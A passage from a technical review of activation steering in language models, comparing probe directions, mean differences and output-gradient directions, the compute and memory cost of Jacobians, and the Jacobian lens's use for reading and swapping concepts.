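| Sentiment | Gemma | 1.00 | 0.54 | 1.27 | 0.99 |

With matched texts, the probe-like direction became weak at steering sentiment too, and an intermediate direction kept its advantage only in Qwen. The values for truthfulness in Gemma are high mostly because the mean difference steered less strongly, with its effect falling to a third when the instruction was removed. In every row, the best direction for steering was still closer to $\Delta\mu$ than the best direction for probing.

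The researchers also tested ten layers for each model and concept, using a coarser set of six directions, and the same ordering held in 59 of the 60 combinations. For both probing and steering, they grouped all the directions that their data could not distinguish from the best one. Their criterion was fairly lenient because it allowed the two groups to overlap, as long as the steering group lay further towards $\Delta\mu$. The groups did not overlap in 55 of the 59 cases. The ordering failed only for truthfulness at a very early layer of Llama, where the mean difference did not steer the model at all.

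The ordering also held when they rotated the hidden state towards a direction instead of adding the direction, although the rotation reached the required side effect in only four of six cases. So the gap between the best probe and the best push looks robust, but the location of the best push varies with the concept, layer, texts and method.

The gap between the probe and the mean difference is smaller for a third concept, answering "I don't know". The researchers asked the models 4,000 factual questions, allowed "I don't know" as an answer, and steered towards it. They separated uncertain errors, where a model's wrong answer rarely recurred when they sampled again, from confident errors, where it nearly always did. Steering with the mean difference converted an extra 44%, 30% and 18% of uncertain errors into "I don't know" in Llama, Qwen and Gemma, but at most 5% of confident ones. The probe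 direction converted 32%, 28% and 18% of uncertain errors, so it was clearly weaker only in Llama. The best probe for this concept lay at $3\tau$ or beyond, closer to the mean difference than the best probe for truthfulness was.

Moving directions between models gives separate evidence that a filter, which scores hidden states, is different from a push, which is added to them. Sadeghi and Becker used neutral text to fit linear maps between the hidden states of each pair of models. To move a push, one applies the map from the first model to the second. A probe is a filter and has to give the second model's states the same scores, so moving it requires the transpose of the map from the second model to the first. Probes moved this way kept 81% to 91% of the above-chance AUROC of the target model's own probe. Probes moved into Gemma by the rule for pushes kept at most 17%.

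When mapped by its own rule, the mean difference kept 44% to 93% of its steering effect. The corresponding probe kept more of its performance, measured by AUROC, in 11 of 12 cases. This comparison is rough because AUROC has a ceiling, so a slightly worse probe can score almost as well, and because the maps fitted the concept texts poorly.

The main limit on these results is that Sadeghi and Becker computed every direction in the family from a formula instead of training a probe. They had fewer examples than vector entries, so their covariance matrix had no inverse, and even the small-$\lambda$ end of the family is not a true Fisher discriminant. A logistic probe with a light penalty may point in a completely different direction. Sadeghi and Becker also measured shifts in likelihoods, which may be too small to change the model's answer.

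### When the two directions nearly coincide

The probe direction $\Sigma^{-1}\Delta\mu$ is parallel to the mean difference $\Delta\mu$ whenever $\Delta\mu$ is an eigenvector of $\Sigma$. This is always true if states vary equally in all directions within a class, because $\Sigma$ is then a multiple of the identity.

Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) got a similar result with trained probes in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*. They had Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3.6 27B answer prompts under contrasting instructions, such as to admit a mistake or to deflect questions about it. They averaged the hidden states over each response, fitted a logistic regression and used its weights to steer. For compassion, the mean cosine between the probe and the mean difference was 0.99 in Llama and 0.98 in Qwen. For honesty, it was 0.94 in Llama but 0.80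 in Qwen, an angle of about 37 degrees.

Herbster and colleagues attribute the drop to greater overlap between the classes, which makes the probe rotate to improve its accuracy. They suggest that logistic regression may be preferable in such cases because it optimises for telling the classes apart. Sadeghi and Becker's results suggest the opposite for steering, since the rotation that improves accuracy weakened the steering effect in their models.

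The two studies' results probably differ partly because of their data. Averaging over a whole response removes much of the variation between tokens, and contrasting instructions move the classes far apart, whereas Sadeghi and Becker read only the last token of texts that varied widely. A trained probe can steer when the classes are this distinct. In Llama, adding the honesty probe's direction under instructions to deceive raised the average honesty score, assigned by another language model, from 24 to 75 out of 100. Computing the cosine between the probe and the mean difference is a practical check before choosing between them, and it takes little compute.

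### Gradients through a probe

The phrase "gradient-based intervention" often refers to something other than the output gradient. Davies, Jiang and Zhai (2023), in *Competence-Based Analysis of Language Models*, introduced it for a form of causal probing, which alters a hidden state with the help of a trained probe and then lets the model finish its computation. If $f$ is the probe, $y'$ the reading it should give and $L$ its loss, the basic update is

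$$h \leftarrow h - \eta\,\nabla_h L(f(h), y').$$

This formula doesn't include the unembedding matrix or the layers above $h$. A small enough step along an output gradient is guaranteed to raise the model's own score, because the gradient is the derivative of that score, whereas a step along the probe's gradient is only guaranteed to raise the probe's score.

For a logistic probe, this gradient is always a multiple of the weight vector $w$. With $y'=1$, for example, the update is $\eta(1-p)\,w$ for any $h$. The gradient gives a new direction only when the probe is more complex, and Davies and colleagues value the method because it works with any differentiable probe.

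Tucker, Qian and Levy (2021), in *What if This Modified That?*, had already used this approach to test whether BERT, an older transformer that fills in blanks, relies on the grammar that probes find in it. They wrote ambiguous sentences such as "The woman saw the boy and the dog ___ falling", where "were" implies that she saw both and "was" implies that "the dog" starts a new clause. They changed BERT's hidden states along the probe's gradient until the probe predicted the grammatical structure they wanted, then passed the altered states through the remaining layers.

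The researchers used a three-layer probe, trained to predict how far apart two words are in the sentence's grammatical tree, to change the model's states to fit the plural structure. This made plural verbs more likely when they intervened at any of layers 6 to 14. A probe for each word's depth in the tree also recovered the structure well, but using it to change the states had no consistent effect on the verb.

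In a version of BERT trained to answer questions, no probe gave consistent results. The probes detected the intended structure in the altered states, but the model's answers depended more on which layer the researchers altered than on which structure they imposed. Tucker and colleagues suggest that this model does not use the grammatical information its probes detect, though they say the results cannot prove it. A probe can also do some of the grammatical analysis itself, in which case detecting the intended structure is weak evidence about the model.

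Later work makes the null result harder to interpret. *Uncovering Intermediate Variables in Transformers using Circuit Probing* (Lepori, Serre and Pavlick, 2023) tried the method on small transformers trained to do modular arithmetic, where other techniques could establish which intermediate values the model used. One model computed $a^2 - b^2$, and several methods indicated that it did so by first computing $a^2$ and $b^2$. Changing the model's states so that a probe for either square predicted a different value did not change the answer in the intended way.

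In a model trained on two tasks, nonlinear probes could read out even a value that the current task did not need. Using those probes' gradients to change the model's states again gave no evidence that any value mattered, including the values the model used. Lepori and colleagues conclude that the altered states acted as adversarial examples, which change the probe's output without carrying the intended change. An unchanged model output is therefore weak evidence that the model ignores a concept, because the altered state may only reflect a flaw in the probe.

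Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, examined a different failure, in which an intervention also changes properties it should leave alone. They altered BERT's representation of whether a sentence's subject was singular or plural, as in "the boy with the keys", and checked the result with separate probes trained on other data. They scored each method out of 1 on completeness, which measures how fully the subject's number changed, and selectivity, which measures how well the other noun's number was preserved.

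In the final layer, three gradient attacks on a nonlinear probe scored 0.73 to 0.89 for completeness but 0.37 to 0.40 for selectivity. AlterRep, which pushes states across the boundaries of linear classifiers, scored 1.00 for completeness and 0.72 for selectivity. In the first nine of the 12 layers, the gradient attacks balanced the two scores better than AlterRep.

Canby and colleagues also altered BERT's final layer and measured the effect on its choice of verb. BERT normally chose the correct form 98.6% of the time, and AlterRep reduced this to nearly zero at most strengths. The gradient attacks could reduce it as much, but only at strengths where they also badly distorted the grammatical number of the other noun.

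## What does the gradient cost when the layers above are nonlinear?

At the final normalised state, the output-gradient direction can be read directly from $W_U$. At an earlier layer the direction is $J^\top g$, which takes more time and memory to compute. It is also less reliable, because the gradient of a nonlinear function changes as the hidden state moves.

### Counting backward passes

Backpropagation starts with $g$, the gradient at the final state, and multiplies it by the transposed Jacobian of one layer at a time, from the top layer $L$ downwards:

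$$J^\top g = J_{\ell+1}^\top\, J_{\ell+2}^\top \cdots J_L^\top\, g.$$

This operation is a vector–Jacobian product. It takes one forward pass, which runs the model and stores its intermediate values, and one backward pass. The backward pass multiplies by one layer's Jacobian at a time, and each result is the gradient at the layer just reached, so a single backward pass gives the output-gradient direction at every layer it reaches and at every token position.

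Computing the full Jacobian $J$ takes $d$ backward passes, one for each entry of the hidden state, because a pass that starts from a vector with a 1 in entry $i$ and zeros elsewhere returns only row $i$. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes this procedure for Jacobians averaged over 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens each. In a model with $d = 4{,}096$, that would take about 4.1 million backward passes.

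Computing the averaged direction for one token takes only 1,000 backward passes, one from the token's row $w_t$ for each prompt. This works because averaging the products $J^\top w_t$ gives the same vector as averaging the Jacobians first and then multiplying by $w_t$. The notes to *J-Lenses for Olmo 3 7B across training*, a set of published Jacobian directions, report a discrepancy of $5.4 \times 10^{-7}$ between this shortcut and the brute-force matrix.

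For several concepts, the number of backward passes depends on how many independent directions their targets span. *DV-Lens* (2026) finds $r$ perpendicular vectors that span the targets and backpropagates them through the model. Computing the gradient for any of the concepts then takes one small matrix multiplication and no further backward pass. Fifty logit differences need at most 50 passes per prompt, and a whole vocabulary needs at most $d$, because each row of $W_U$ has $d$ entries.

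| Direction wanted ($d = 4{,}096$) | Backward passes per prompt | Backward passes for 1,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Row of $W_U$, used as it is | 0 | 0 |
| One token or one logit difference | 1 | 1,000 |
| Fifty logit differences | up to 50 | up to 50,000 |
| Every token, from the full Jacobian | 4,096 | 4,096,000 |

*Anthropic's J-Lens*, an engineering analysis on the forum LessWrong, timed the full calculation on GPT-2 medium, which has 24 layers and $d = 1{,}024$. One 128-token prompt took 22.4 seconds on a single L4 graphics card, so 1,000 prompts would take six to seven hours. A backward pass took about 1.3 times as long as a forward pass, and would take longer in training, which also requires gradients for the weights. By the analysis's estimate, an 8-billion-parameter model with $d = 4{,}096$ would need about 90 times as much arithmetic for the same number of prompts.

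The computing time depends on the earliest layer the backward pass must reach. In the GPT-2 timings, reaching layer 12 works out to about 14 seconds per prompt and reaching layer 4 to about 24, including all the layers in between. Early layers also need more prompts. The error in the averaged Jacobian fell with the square root of the number of prompts, but it was about four times as large at layer 4 as at layer 20, so matching layer 20's accuracy at layer 4 would take about 16 times as many prompts.

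Averaging over fewer prompts may be good enough. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports that in Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5, averages over as few as 10 prompts beat the logit lens and the tuned lens in its tests, and that more prompts brought modest gains. Using 10 prompts would cut the 4.1 million passes to about 41,000.

### Random vectors and low-rank methods

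Random vectors offer another way to reduce the cost of the full matrix. Let $u$ be a vector whose entries are each $+1$ or $-1$ at random. Over many draws, the average of $uu^\top$ is the identity matrix, so

$$\mathbb{E}\!\left[u\,(u^\top J)\right] = J.$$

One backward pass starting from a random vector $u$ gives the row $u^\top J$, and multiplying this row on the left by $u$ gives a noisy estimate of the entire matrix $J$. The method adapts Hutchinson's estimator, which uses random vectors to estimate a matrix's trace, the sum of its diagonal entries. *Flow Perturbation++* (2026), a study of generative flow models, likewise counts one backward pass per random vector to estimate the trace, compared with one per dimension to compute the exact matrix.

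*jspace-lenses*, a collection of ready-made Jacobians for open models, used a Hutchinson estimator on Llama 3.1 8B, with 32 random vectors and 1,000 prompts. With one backward pass per vector for each prompt, this takes 32,000 passes, 1/128 as many as the exact method.

The price is noise. If $J$ were the same for every prompt, the error after $N$ draws, relative to the size of the matrix, would be

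$$\sqrt{\frac{d-1}{N}}.$$

With $d = 4{,}096$ and 32 draws on one prompt, the error is about 11 times the size of the matrix, so the estimate is useless. With 32,000 draws, the error falls to about 0.36 times the matrix's size. If $J$ were the identity, a token's estimated direction would then have a cosine of about 0.94 with the true one. Real Jacobians differ between prompts, which adds to the noise. Hutchinson estimation therefore suits computing directions for a whole vocabulary, averaged over many prompts. For fewer than 32 tokens, backpropagating from each token's own row takes fewer passes and adds none of this noise.

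Low-rank methods save work when a matrix acts strongly on only a few directions, but the averaged Jacobian may act strongly on many. *Anthropic's J-Lens* reports that capturing 90% of its spectral variance in GPT-2 medium took between 562 and 858 of the 1,024 dimensions. Low-rank methods are more promising when only changes in the predictions matter, because a model usually gives high probability to just a few tokens. *FishBack* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses this to compute a different steering direction for 8-billion-parameter models in a few hundred partial forward passes per case.

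### What each nonlinear part does to the gradient

The identity part of a layer's Jacobian passes the gradient down unchanged. The derivatives of the attention and feed-forward steps depend on the prompt, and each nonlinearity affects them differently.

Each layer normalises the hidden state before attention and again before the feed-forward step, and the derivative of this normalisation has the same form as at the end of the model. A push along the hidden state therefore doesn't change the input to either step in that layer. The residual connection still carries the push upward, which changes the size of later updates relative to the state.

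Attention spreads the effect of a push across positions. One attention head at position $t'$ computes a weighted sum $\sum_s a_{t's} W x_s$, where $x_s$ is the normalised state at position $s$, $W$ is a fixed matrix and the weights $a_{t's}$ add up to one. To first order, changing the state at position $t$ by $\delta$ changes this sum by

$$a_{t't}\,W\delta \;+\; \sum_s \Delta a_{t's}\, W x_s.$$

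The first term is the extra content that the head copies from position $t$. The second comes from changes in the attention weights, since $\delta$ also affects how well the key at position $t$ matches the queries at later positions. So a push at one word can change a later prediction by increasing the attention weight on that word, even if the content copied from it stays much the same.

Attention weights come from a softmax, which is nearly flat when one position dominates. The gradient is then almost zero, even though a large enough push would have a large effect. This is called saturation. Suppose a later position attends to two earlier words, and the word of interest has an attention score 6 below the other's. Its weight and the slope of that weight with respect to the score are both about 0.0025. A linear forecast for raising the score by 6 gives a weight of about 0.017, but the true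 weight would be 0.5 because the two scores would be equal.

In the feed-forward step, saturation can even reverse the sign of the gradient. Many recent models use gated units, which multiply two numbers computed from the state. In the Llama 3 models, one unit's output is

$$\mathrm{swish}(a)\,b, \qquad \mathrm{swish}(a) = \frac{a}{1+e^{-a}},$$

where $a$ controls the gate and $b$ carries the content. Let $b = 1$ and $a = -6$, so that the gate is almost closed and the output is about $-0.015$. The slope with respect to $a$ is about $-0.012$. Anyone following the gradient to increase the output would lower $a$ and keep the gate shut. Raising $a$ by 8 would open it and lift the output to 1.76, whereas the linear forecast is a fall to $-0.11$.

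Using a logit difference as the score avoids saturation in the final softmax but not inside the layers. Integrated gradients, which GrAInS used to select tokens, reduce saturation there, but each point where the gradient is computed requires another forward and backward pass.

### How far one gradient can be trusted

For a push of strength $\alpha$ along $v$, the change in a score $s$ is

$$s(h+\alpha v) - s(h) = \alpha\,\nabla_h s\cdot v + \tfrac{\alpha^2}{2}\, v^\top \nabla_h^2 s\; v + \cdots,$$

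where $\nabla_h^2 s$ is the matrix of second derivatives. The gradient captures only the first term. For small pushes, doubling the strength roughly quadruples the error and so doubles it relative to the predicted change. How soon the error matters varies with the direction. Shafran and Geva's predictions of KL divergence held up well for random directions even at high strengths, but a steering vector is meant to have an unusually large effect, so their result may not carry over.

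One way to take a larger step is to divide it into several small ones and recompute the gradient after each, as Plug and Play Language Models did for the cached keys and values. Each step then needs its own forward and backward pass.

A different check is to compute the Jacobian–vector product, $Jv$, which gives the first-order effect on every logit of a push along any direction $v$, including a probe's. *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (2026) computes it by differentiating twice, which takes a constant number of passes however large $d$ is. This method cannot use the fused attention code that makes current models fast, because that code does not support second derivatives.

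Finite differences are simpler. This method runs the model twice, with small pushes in opposite directions, and divides the difference between the results by the distance between the pushes. *JLence*, an open-source reproduction of the Jacobian lens, got within about 0.5% to 2% of the exact product this way. If the step is too small, rounding errors dominate. On Gemma 2 9B, the error was 0.5% with a step of 0.1, 7% with 0.01 and 33% with 0.001. Running the model with the full-strength push avoids the linear approximation, but it tests one candidate direction at a time and does not find a better one.

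A gradient from one prompt may also fail on another, where attention patterns and gate values differ. In *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026) plotted the 100 largest singular values of Jacobians from prompts on a range of topics. Singular values measure how strongly a matrix stretches different directions. In all four open models they tried, the average Jacobian differed from the individual ones. Averaging gives one direction that can be reused across prompts, but it may not be the gradient for any particular prompt.

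### Freezing the nonlinear parts

Some methods treat the nonlinear factors as constants during the backward pass. *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (Golden, 2025) does this throughout the network. Each operation can be written as $A(x)\,x$, where the matrix $A(x)$ depends on the input $x$. Normalisation multiplies the state by one over its size, attention multiplies it by the attention weights, and a gated unit multiplies it by the gate. Golden computes these factors as usual, then "detaches" them so that backpropagation ignores how they depend on $x$.

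The model's output stays exactly the same, but its derivative changes. The result is a detached Jacobian $J_i^+$ for each input token $i$, and together these matrices reproduce the final state:

$$y = \sum_i J_i^+\, x_i.$$

Here $x_i$ is the vector the model looks up for token $i$. In double precision, the relative error was below $10^{-13}$ for models in the Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families. Multiplying the ordinary Jacobian by the input in the same way gave a result far from the output. The method depends on the linear layers having no constant terms, which is true of many open models.

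The detached Jacobian is exact at one input, but that does not make it a better guide to steering, as the swish function shows. At $a = 2$, swish is 1.76 and the frozen factor is 0.88, which gives the right value when multiplied by 2. But the true slope is 1.09, so the frozen version underestimates the effect of a small push by about a fifth. At $a = -6$, the frozen factor is $+0.0025$, which has the right sign for a push that opens the gate but is far too small to predict the result.

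When the gate or the attention weights are frozen, the gradient omits any effect that steering has by changing them. It describes how the model produced its current output, but steering depends on what the model would produce from a different state. Golden notes that the detached Jacobian is accurate only at the input where it was computed, not at nearby inputs. Golden also used detached Jacobians to insert concepts into unrelated text, but applied them as matrices to the new input, which does not test adding a single gradient vector.

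Even with detaching, the full matrix is slow to compute. For an input of only eight tokens, it took about 10 seconds for Llama 3.2 3B on a 24 GB GPU and 20 seconds for Qwen 3 14B on a 40 GB GPU. Golden's detached Jacobians were close to low-rank, unlike the averaged ones in GPT-2 medium, so Lanczos iteration could replace the full calculation. This method finds a matrix's strongest directions from repeated matrix-vector products, and for Gemma 3 4B it found the top 16 for inputs of up to 100 tokens.

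A milder version freezes only the attention weights. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* tried this on Sonnet 4.5 and found results broadly similar to those from the ordinary gradient, though in some cases removing the resulting directions from the hidden states changed the output more. This may be because the slopes of the attention weights vary so much between prompts that they add mostly noise to an average. The experiment removed directions instead of adding them, so it is only indirect evidence about steering.

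### What a probe costs instead

Training a probe requires labelled texts and one forward pass for each, but no backward pass through the model. The forward passes can stop at the probed layer. Fitting the probe takes little compute. Inverting a covariance matrix with $d = 4{,}096$ takes roughly as much arithmetic as running an 8-billion-parameter model on nine tokens, and computing the mean difference doesn't require an inversion.

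For one concept, the two methods differ little in computing time. At a layer halfway up the model, with texts of equal length, training a probe on 100 examples takes as long as 50 full forward passes. Averaging a gradient over 25 unlabelled prompts takes as long as about 41, if a backward pass takes 1.3 times as long as a forward pass. A gradient from a single prompt takes less than two. Labels usually cost more than computing time, so the gradient is cheaper when a few tokens clearly represent the concept, and the probe is cheaper when a labelled dataset already exists.

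Training probes for a whole vocabulary requires examples for every word, which the gradient doesn't need. The nearest equivalent to a full set of probes is the "template lens" in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. For each of about 12,700 common words, Claude wrote short passages that led up to the word without using it. The researchers averaged the hidden states at the end of the passages, subtracted the average for the other words and multiplied by an inverse covariance matrix, much like the discriminant in a linear probe. If each word had ten passages, this would take 127,000 forward passes, compared with about 102,000 backward passes for a full Jacobian over 25 prompts at $d = 4{,}096$. The template lens also covers words that span several tokens, such as "photosynthesis", but it requires generating the passages first.

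Whenever the model's weights change, the hidden states for the probes must be collected again and the Jacobians recomputed, though the labelled texts can be reused. *Lexical Reference Frames* (2026) stresses this when comparing Jacobians with its own method, which reads hidden states by running them forward through the remaining layers. By its formula, a Jacobian fitted on 1,000 prompts in a 32-layer model with $d = 4{,}096$ takes less total compute than the forward-only method only after about 124,000 sequences, each read at every layer. In its experiments, fitting the Jacobian took 18 and 44 times as long as setting up the forward-only method and reading all the test sequences.

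The probe has a clearer advantage in memory use. A plain forward pass can discard each layer's intermediate values once the next layer has used them, but backpropagation has to keep them. *JLence* ran Gemma 2 9B on a computer with 64 GB of memory, of which the weights took up about 34 GB. Computing the full Jacobian meant keeping the intermediate values through thousands of backward passes, and the process ran out of memory if it averaged over more than about 128 tokens of text at a time. Processing several rows of the Jacobian at once is faster but uses even more memory.

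At 32-bit precision, a steering vector with 4,096 entries takes 16 kilobytes, whether it comes from a probe or a gradient. A full Jacobian takes 67 megabytes per layer, or about 2.1 gigabytes for 32 layers. Storing a separate vector for each of 128,000 tokens would take about 2.1 gigabytes for a single layer, so it is usually better to store the Jacobian and multiply it by a row of $W_U$ when needed.

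The difference in compute is largest when the direction must change with each generated token. A probe direction or an averaged gradient is fixed, so using it requires only one vector addition. A fresh gradient halfway up the model requires a forward pass, a backward pass through the upper half, and a second forward pass through that half with the steering vector added. At the speeds measured for GPT-2 medium, this would more than double the time per token, and ten gradient steps would multiply it by about 12.

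## What changes when the gradient is averaged over many prompts?

Averaging the Jacobian over many prompts gives each token one fixed direction per layer, instead of a new gradient for each prompt. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., Anthropic, July 2026) introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which uses this average both to read hidden states and to steer the model.

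### What the average covers

Let $J^{(x)}_{t\to t'}$ be the Jacobian, on prompt $x$, from the layer-$\ell$ state at position $t$ to the final state at position $t'$. The lens for layer $\ell$ is the average

$$J_\ell = \underset{x,\; t \le t'}{\mathrm{mean}}\; J^{(x)}_{t\to t'}.$$

Here $t$ is the position of a push and $t'$ is the position where it takes effect. The average is over such pairs in 1,000 prompts that resemble pretraining text. It includes later positions because a push can make a word more likely several tokens later without affecting the next token.

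The J-lens vectors are the rows of $W_U J_\ell$. As a column, the vector for token $a$ is $v_a = J_\ell^\top w_a$, which is the output-gradient direction with an averaged Jacobian in place of a single prompt's. To read a hidden state, one multiplies it by $J_\ell$, normalises the result and applies $W_U$. The final normalisation divides every token's score by the same number. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) points out that a token's rank therefore depends only on the dot product of the hidden state with that token's vector, once the vector includes the normalisation gains.

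Suppose the gradient of a token's score is $(1,2)$ on one prompt and $(1,-2)$ on another, so the average is $(1,0)$. A push of length 1 along the average raises the score by 1 on both prompts, while the same push along either prompt's own gradient raises it by about 2.2 on that prompt. But a push along the first prompt's gradient lowers the score by about 1.3 on the second prompt.

Gurnee and colleagues interpret the part that survives averaging as the model's general disposition to say a word, and the part that cancels as how that disposition is used in a particular prompt. Murphy and Brostow show that, among small steering pushes of equal length added at every position, the J-lens vector raises the token's expected score the most, provided the final divisor stays fixed. This follows because the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, and it holds even if no single prompt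 has that gradient.

Ostrow and colleagues worked out which directions survive. They showed that the averaged response to a unit push $v$ factors into

$$\lVert J_\ell v\rVert = a(v)\,\rho_\tau(v)\,\rho_c(v),$$

where $a$ is the average size of the effect, $\rho_\tau$ measures how steady it is across later positions, and $\rho_c$ measures how similar it is across contexts. Both $\rho$ factors lie between 0 and 1. A document's topic has a steady effect, so it survives, while a word's part of speech changes from token to token and largely cancels. A direction that matters on every prompt, but in a different way each time, also disappears. The researchers trained two-layer transformers on artificial sequences in which they could vary each factor, and the lens ranked the directions in the predicted order in nearly every run. They did not test the theory's predictions on full-size language models.

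### Adding a vector or swapping two

The simplest way to steer with the lens is to add $\alpha v_a$ to the hidden state at one or more layers and positions. Gurnee and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 that its activations might contain an implanted thought and asked it to name the thought. They added the J-lens vector for one of 100 concepts to the hidden states of the user's message, and the model named the concept in most trials. When the concept was "lightning", the word appeared where the model had to name the thought and not earlier in the reply. This fits the idea of a general disposition, since the vector made the word available without forcing the model to say it at once.

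The right steering strength is hard to know in advance. Komanduri, Afshar and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mechanistic Uncertainty in Large Language Models via Causal Robustness*, steered three open models along the J-lens vector for the word the lens returned most often in the last ten layers. They increased the push in steps of 1% of the hidden state's length until the answer changed meaning. On trivia questions, Llama 3.1 8B's correct answers changed at 15% on average and its wrong answers at 5%. In the other models and datasets, correct answers also took a stronger push to change, on average.

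The second method, a swap, takes its strength from the hidden state itself. To replace concept $a$ with concept $b$, put their vectors side by side in a matrix $V = [v_a\; v_b]$ and compute

$$c = V^{\dagger}h, \qquad h_{\text{new}} = h + V\left(\sigma(c) - c\right),$$

where $\sigma$ exchanges the two entries of $c$. The pseudoinverse $V^\dagger$ finds the combination of the two vectors that comes closest to $h$. Plain dot products would not do, because the vectors for related words overlap.

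For example, let $v_a = (1,0,0)$, $v_b = (0.6,0.8,0)$ and $h = (3.6,0.8,5)$. The dot products are 3.6 and 2.8, which suggests both concepts are strongly present. The pseudoinverse gives coordinates of 3 and 1, since $3v_a + v_b$ reproduces the first two entries of $h$. Swapping the coordinates gives $(2.8,2.4,5)$. The third entry stays the same because both vectors are zero there.

A swap does little if the state contains neither concept, because it then exchanges two numbers near zero. Gurnee and colleagues saw this when they replaced one country, month, animal or number word with another in prompts asking for different facts, such as a country's capital or language. The answer matching the new concept came first in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 at double strength. Most failures occurred where the original concept was only weakly present. Swaps worked best for countries and worst for number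 words.

### How much of a concept vector does the steering?

In the main swap experiment, researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of an item from one of 14 categories, such as sports, and then name it. They swapped the model's choice for another item that had not been among its ten most likely answers. In one trial, swapping "Soccer" for "Rugby" made the model answer "Rugby". Across all trials, the J-lens swap brought the new item into the model's top five answers 88% of the time.

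They then tried concept vectors that did not come from the lens. For each concept, they took the hidden state just before the model answered "Tell me about {concept}" and subtracted the average hidden state for 100 other concepts. This is a mean difference with one example per concept. They split each vector into a J-space part and a remainder. J-space is the set of points formed by adding a few J-lens vectors, here at most 16, with non-negative weights.

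| Direction used in the swap | Share of the concept vector's variance | New item reaches the top five |
|---|---|---|
| J-lens vectors | – | 88% |
| J-space part of the concept vector | 6–7% (median) | 59% |
| Remainder | about 93% | 5% |

The researchers scaled every change to the same size, so the difference comes from direction. Before scaling, the J-space part is only about a quarter as long as the whole concept vector. Most of the length of an ordinary mean difference therefore lies in directions that barely affect which word the model names. But J-lens vectors are built to influence which word the model names, so the test favours them.

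The remainder's small effect might pass through J-space, if later layers detected the concept and wrote it there. To check this, the researchers repeated the swap while clamping the relevant J-lens coordinates to their values from an unsteered run, at every position and layer. The 5% fell to zero. This control is weaker than it looks, because near the output a J-lens vector is almost the token's row of $W_U$, so clamping its coordinate there largely fixes the token's logit regardless of what happened in earlier layers.

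A second experiment avoids that problem by clamping one concept and measuring another. It used questions with an unstated intermediate step. For example, in "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", swapping "spider" for "ant" changes the answer from 8 to 6, although neither animal appears in the prompt. For 90 such prompts, the researchers built a mean difference for each intermediate concept and split it as before. Swapping the J-space part changed the answer to match on 61% of trials, about the same as J-lens vectors (60%). Swapping the remainder did so on 28%, but on only 6% when the researchers clamped the intermediate concept's coordinates. Since they left the answer's coordinates free, this is better evidence that the remainder's effect passes through J-space.

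J-lens vectors do not control everything related to a concept, and one that changes what a model says about a text may not change how the model writes. When the prompt contained a Spanish passage, swapping "Spanish" for "French" over the tokens of the question changed which language the model said the passage was in, and changed the famous author it named from Gabriel García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But when asked to continue the passage, the model still wrote fluent Spanish. The results were similar across eight passages.

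### Do J-lens vectors steer other models?

In November 2026, Murphy and Brostow tested J-lens vectors in 19 open models from five families, with 410 million to 14 billion parameters. They steered towards 300 words, one at a time, by adding each word's vector halfway up the model from position 16 onwards. In 18 models, the intended word was the most probable of 1,500 candidates for 92% to 100% of the 300 words. In Qwen3-8B, the figure was 52%, but it rose to 98.7% when they steered about three-quarters of the way up.

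They also tested whether the lens predicts how a push towards one word affects other words. To first order, a push along $v_a$ changes the score of another word $b$ in proportion to $v_b \cdot v_a$, so a push towards "dog" should raise "puppy" more than "carburettor". They compared these predictions with the measured changes in log-probability, after subtracting the average change for each push and for each word. The mean rank correlation was 0.70, and at most 0.04 when they shuffled the words.

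This agreement is surprising because the pushes were large. Each was as long as a typical hidden state at that layer, whereas Galeone and colleagues needed only 0.6% of that length to remove code fences from Gemma's output. Murphy and Brostow note that each later normalisation rescales the state, so a long push mainly changes its direction. For example, a perpendicular push of equal length turns the state by 45 degrees. The experiment shows that the vectors point the right way in many models, but it measured only next-token probabilities, so it doesn't show whether text written under such a strong push would make sense.

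### Comparison with the logit lens and the tuned lens

The J-lens applies the averaged Jacobian to the hidden state. The logit lens leaves the hidden state unchanged, while the tuned lens applies a matrix and a constant term, both trained at each layer to match the model's final predictions. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) reports that the tuned lens's designers found that the logit lens favours some tokens, is unreliable in early layers and fails entirely on models such as BLOOM and OPT.

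Gurnee and colleagues compared the lenses on six sets of prompts with a known intermediate concept that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. The J-lens ranked this concept higher than the other lenses did on all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was modest for multi-step questions but large for others, such as misspelled words and prompts in other languages. The tuned lens did worst because it tended to give the answer instead of the intermediate concept. For example, when the prompt asked for the colour of the fourth planet from the Sun, the intermediate concept was Mars. The tuned lens gave "red" from 38% of the way up the model onwards, while the J-lens gave "color", then "Mars", then "red".

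The tests more relevant to steering changed the hidden state. On multi-step questions, removing the J-lens direction for the intermediate concept changed the model's predictions about twice as much, measured by KL divergence, as removing the logit-lens or tuned-lens direction. In three Claude models of different sizes, swaps along J-lens vectors also changed the answer substantially more often.

The choice of lens matters more when steering in early layers than in late ones. In the first third of Sonnet 4.5, J-lens vectors were nearly perpendicular to the matching rows of $W_U$. The average cosine rose to about 0.7 by 58% of the way through the model and approached 1 in the last few layers, where the plain row works almost as well. The tuned lens offers little correction in the early layers because its matrix there was close to the identity. Nearly all its advantage in predicting the output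 came from the constant term, which is the same for every input.

The order reverses for next-token prediction. The tuned lens was best at every layer, as its training would suggest, and the J-lens was worse than even the logit lens through most of the model. This may explain part of the negative result in *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2*, a LessWrong post in which the J-lens ranked the correct answer lower than the logit lens did in all 11 layers. Fitting the Jacobian on 150 sequences instead of the original 30 gave almost the same result. The post also reports that the J-lens did worse on the task where it should in theory have an advantage, so the lens may not work equally well in every small model.

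### Concepts longer than one token

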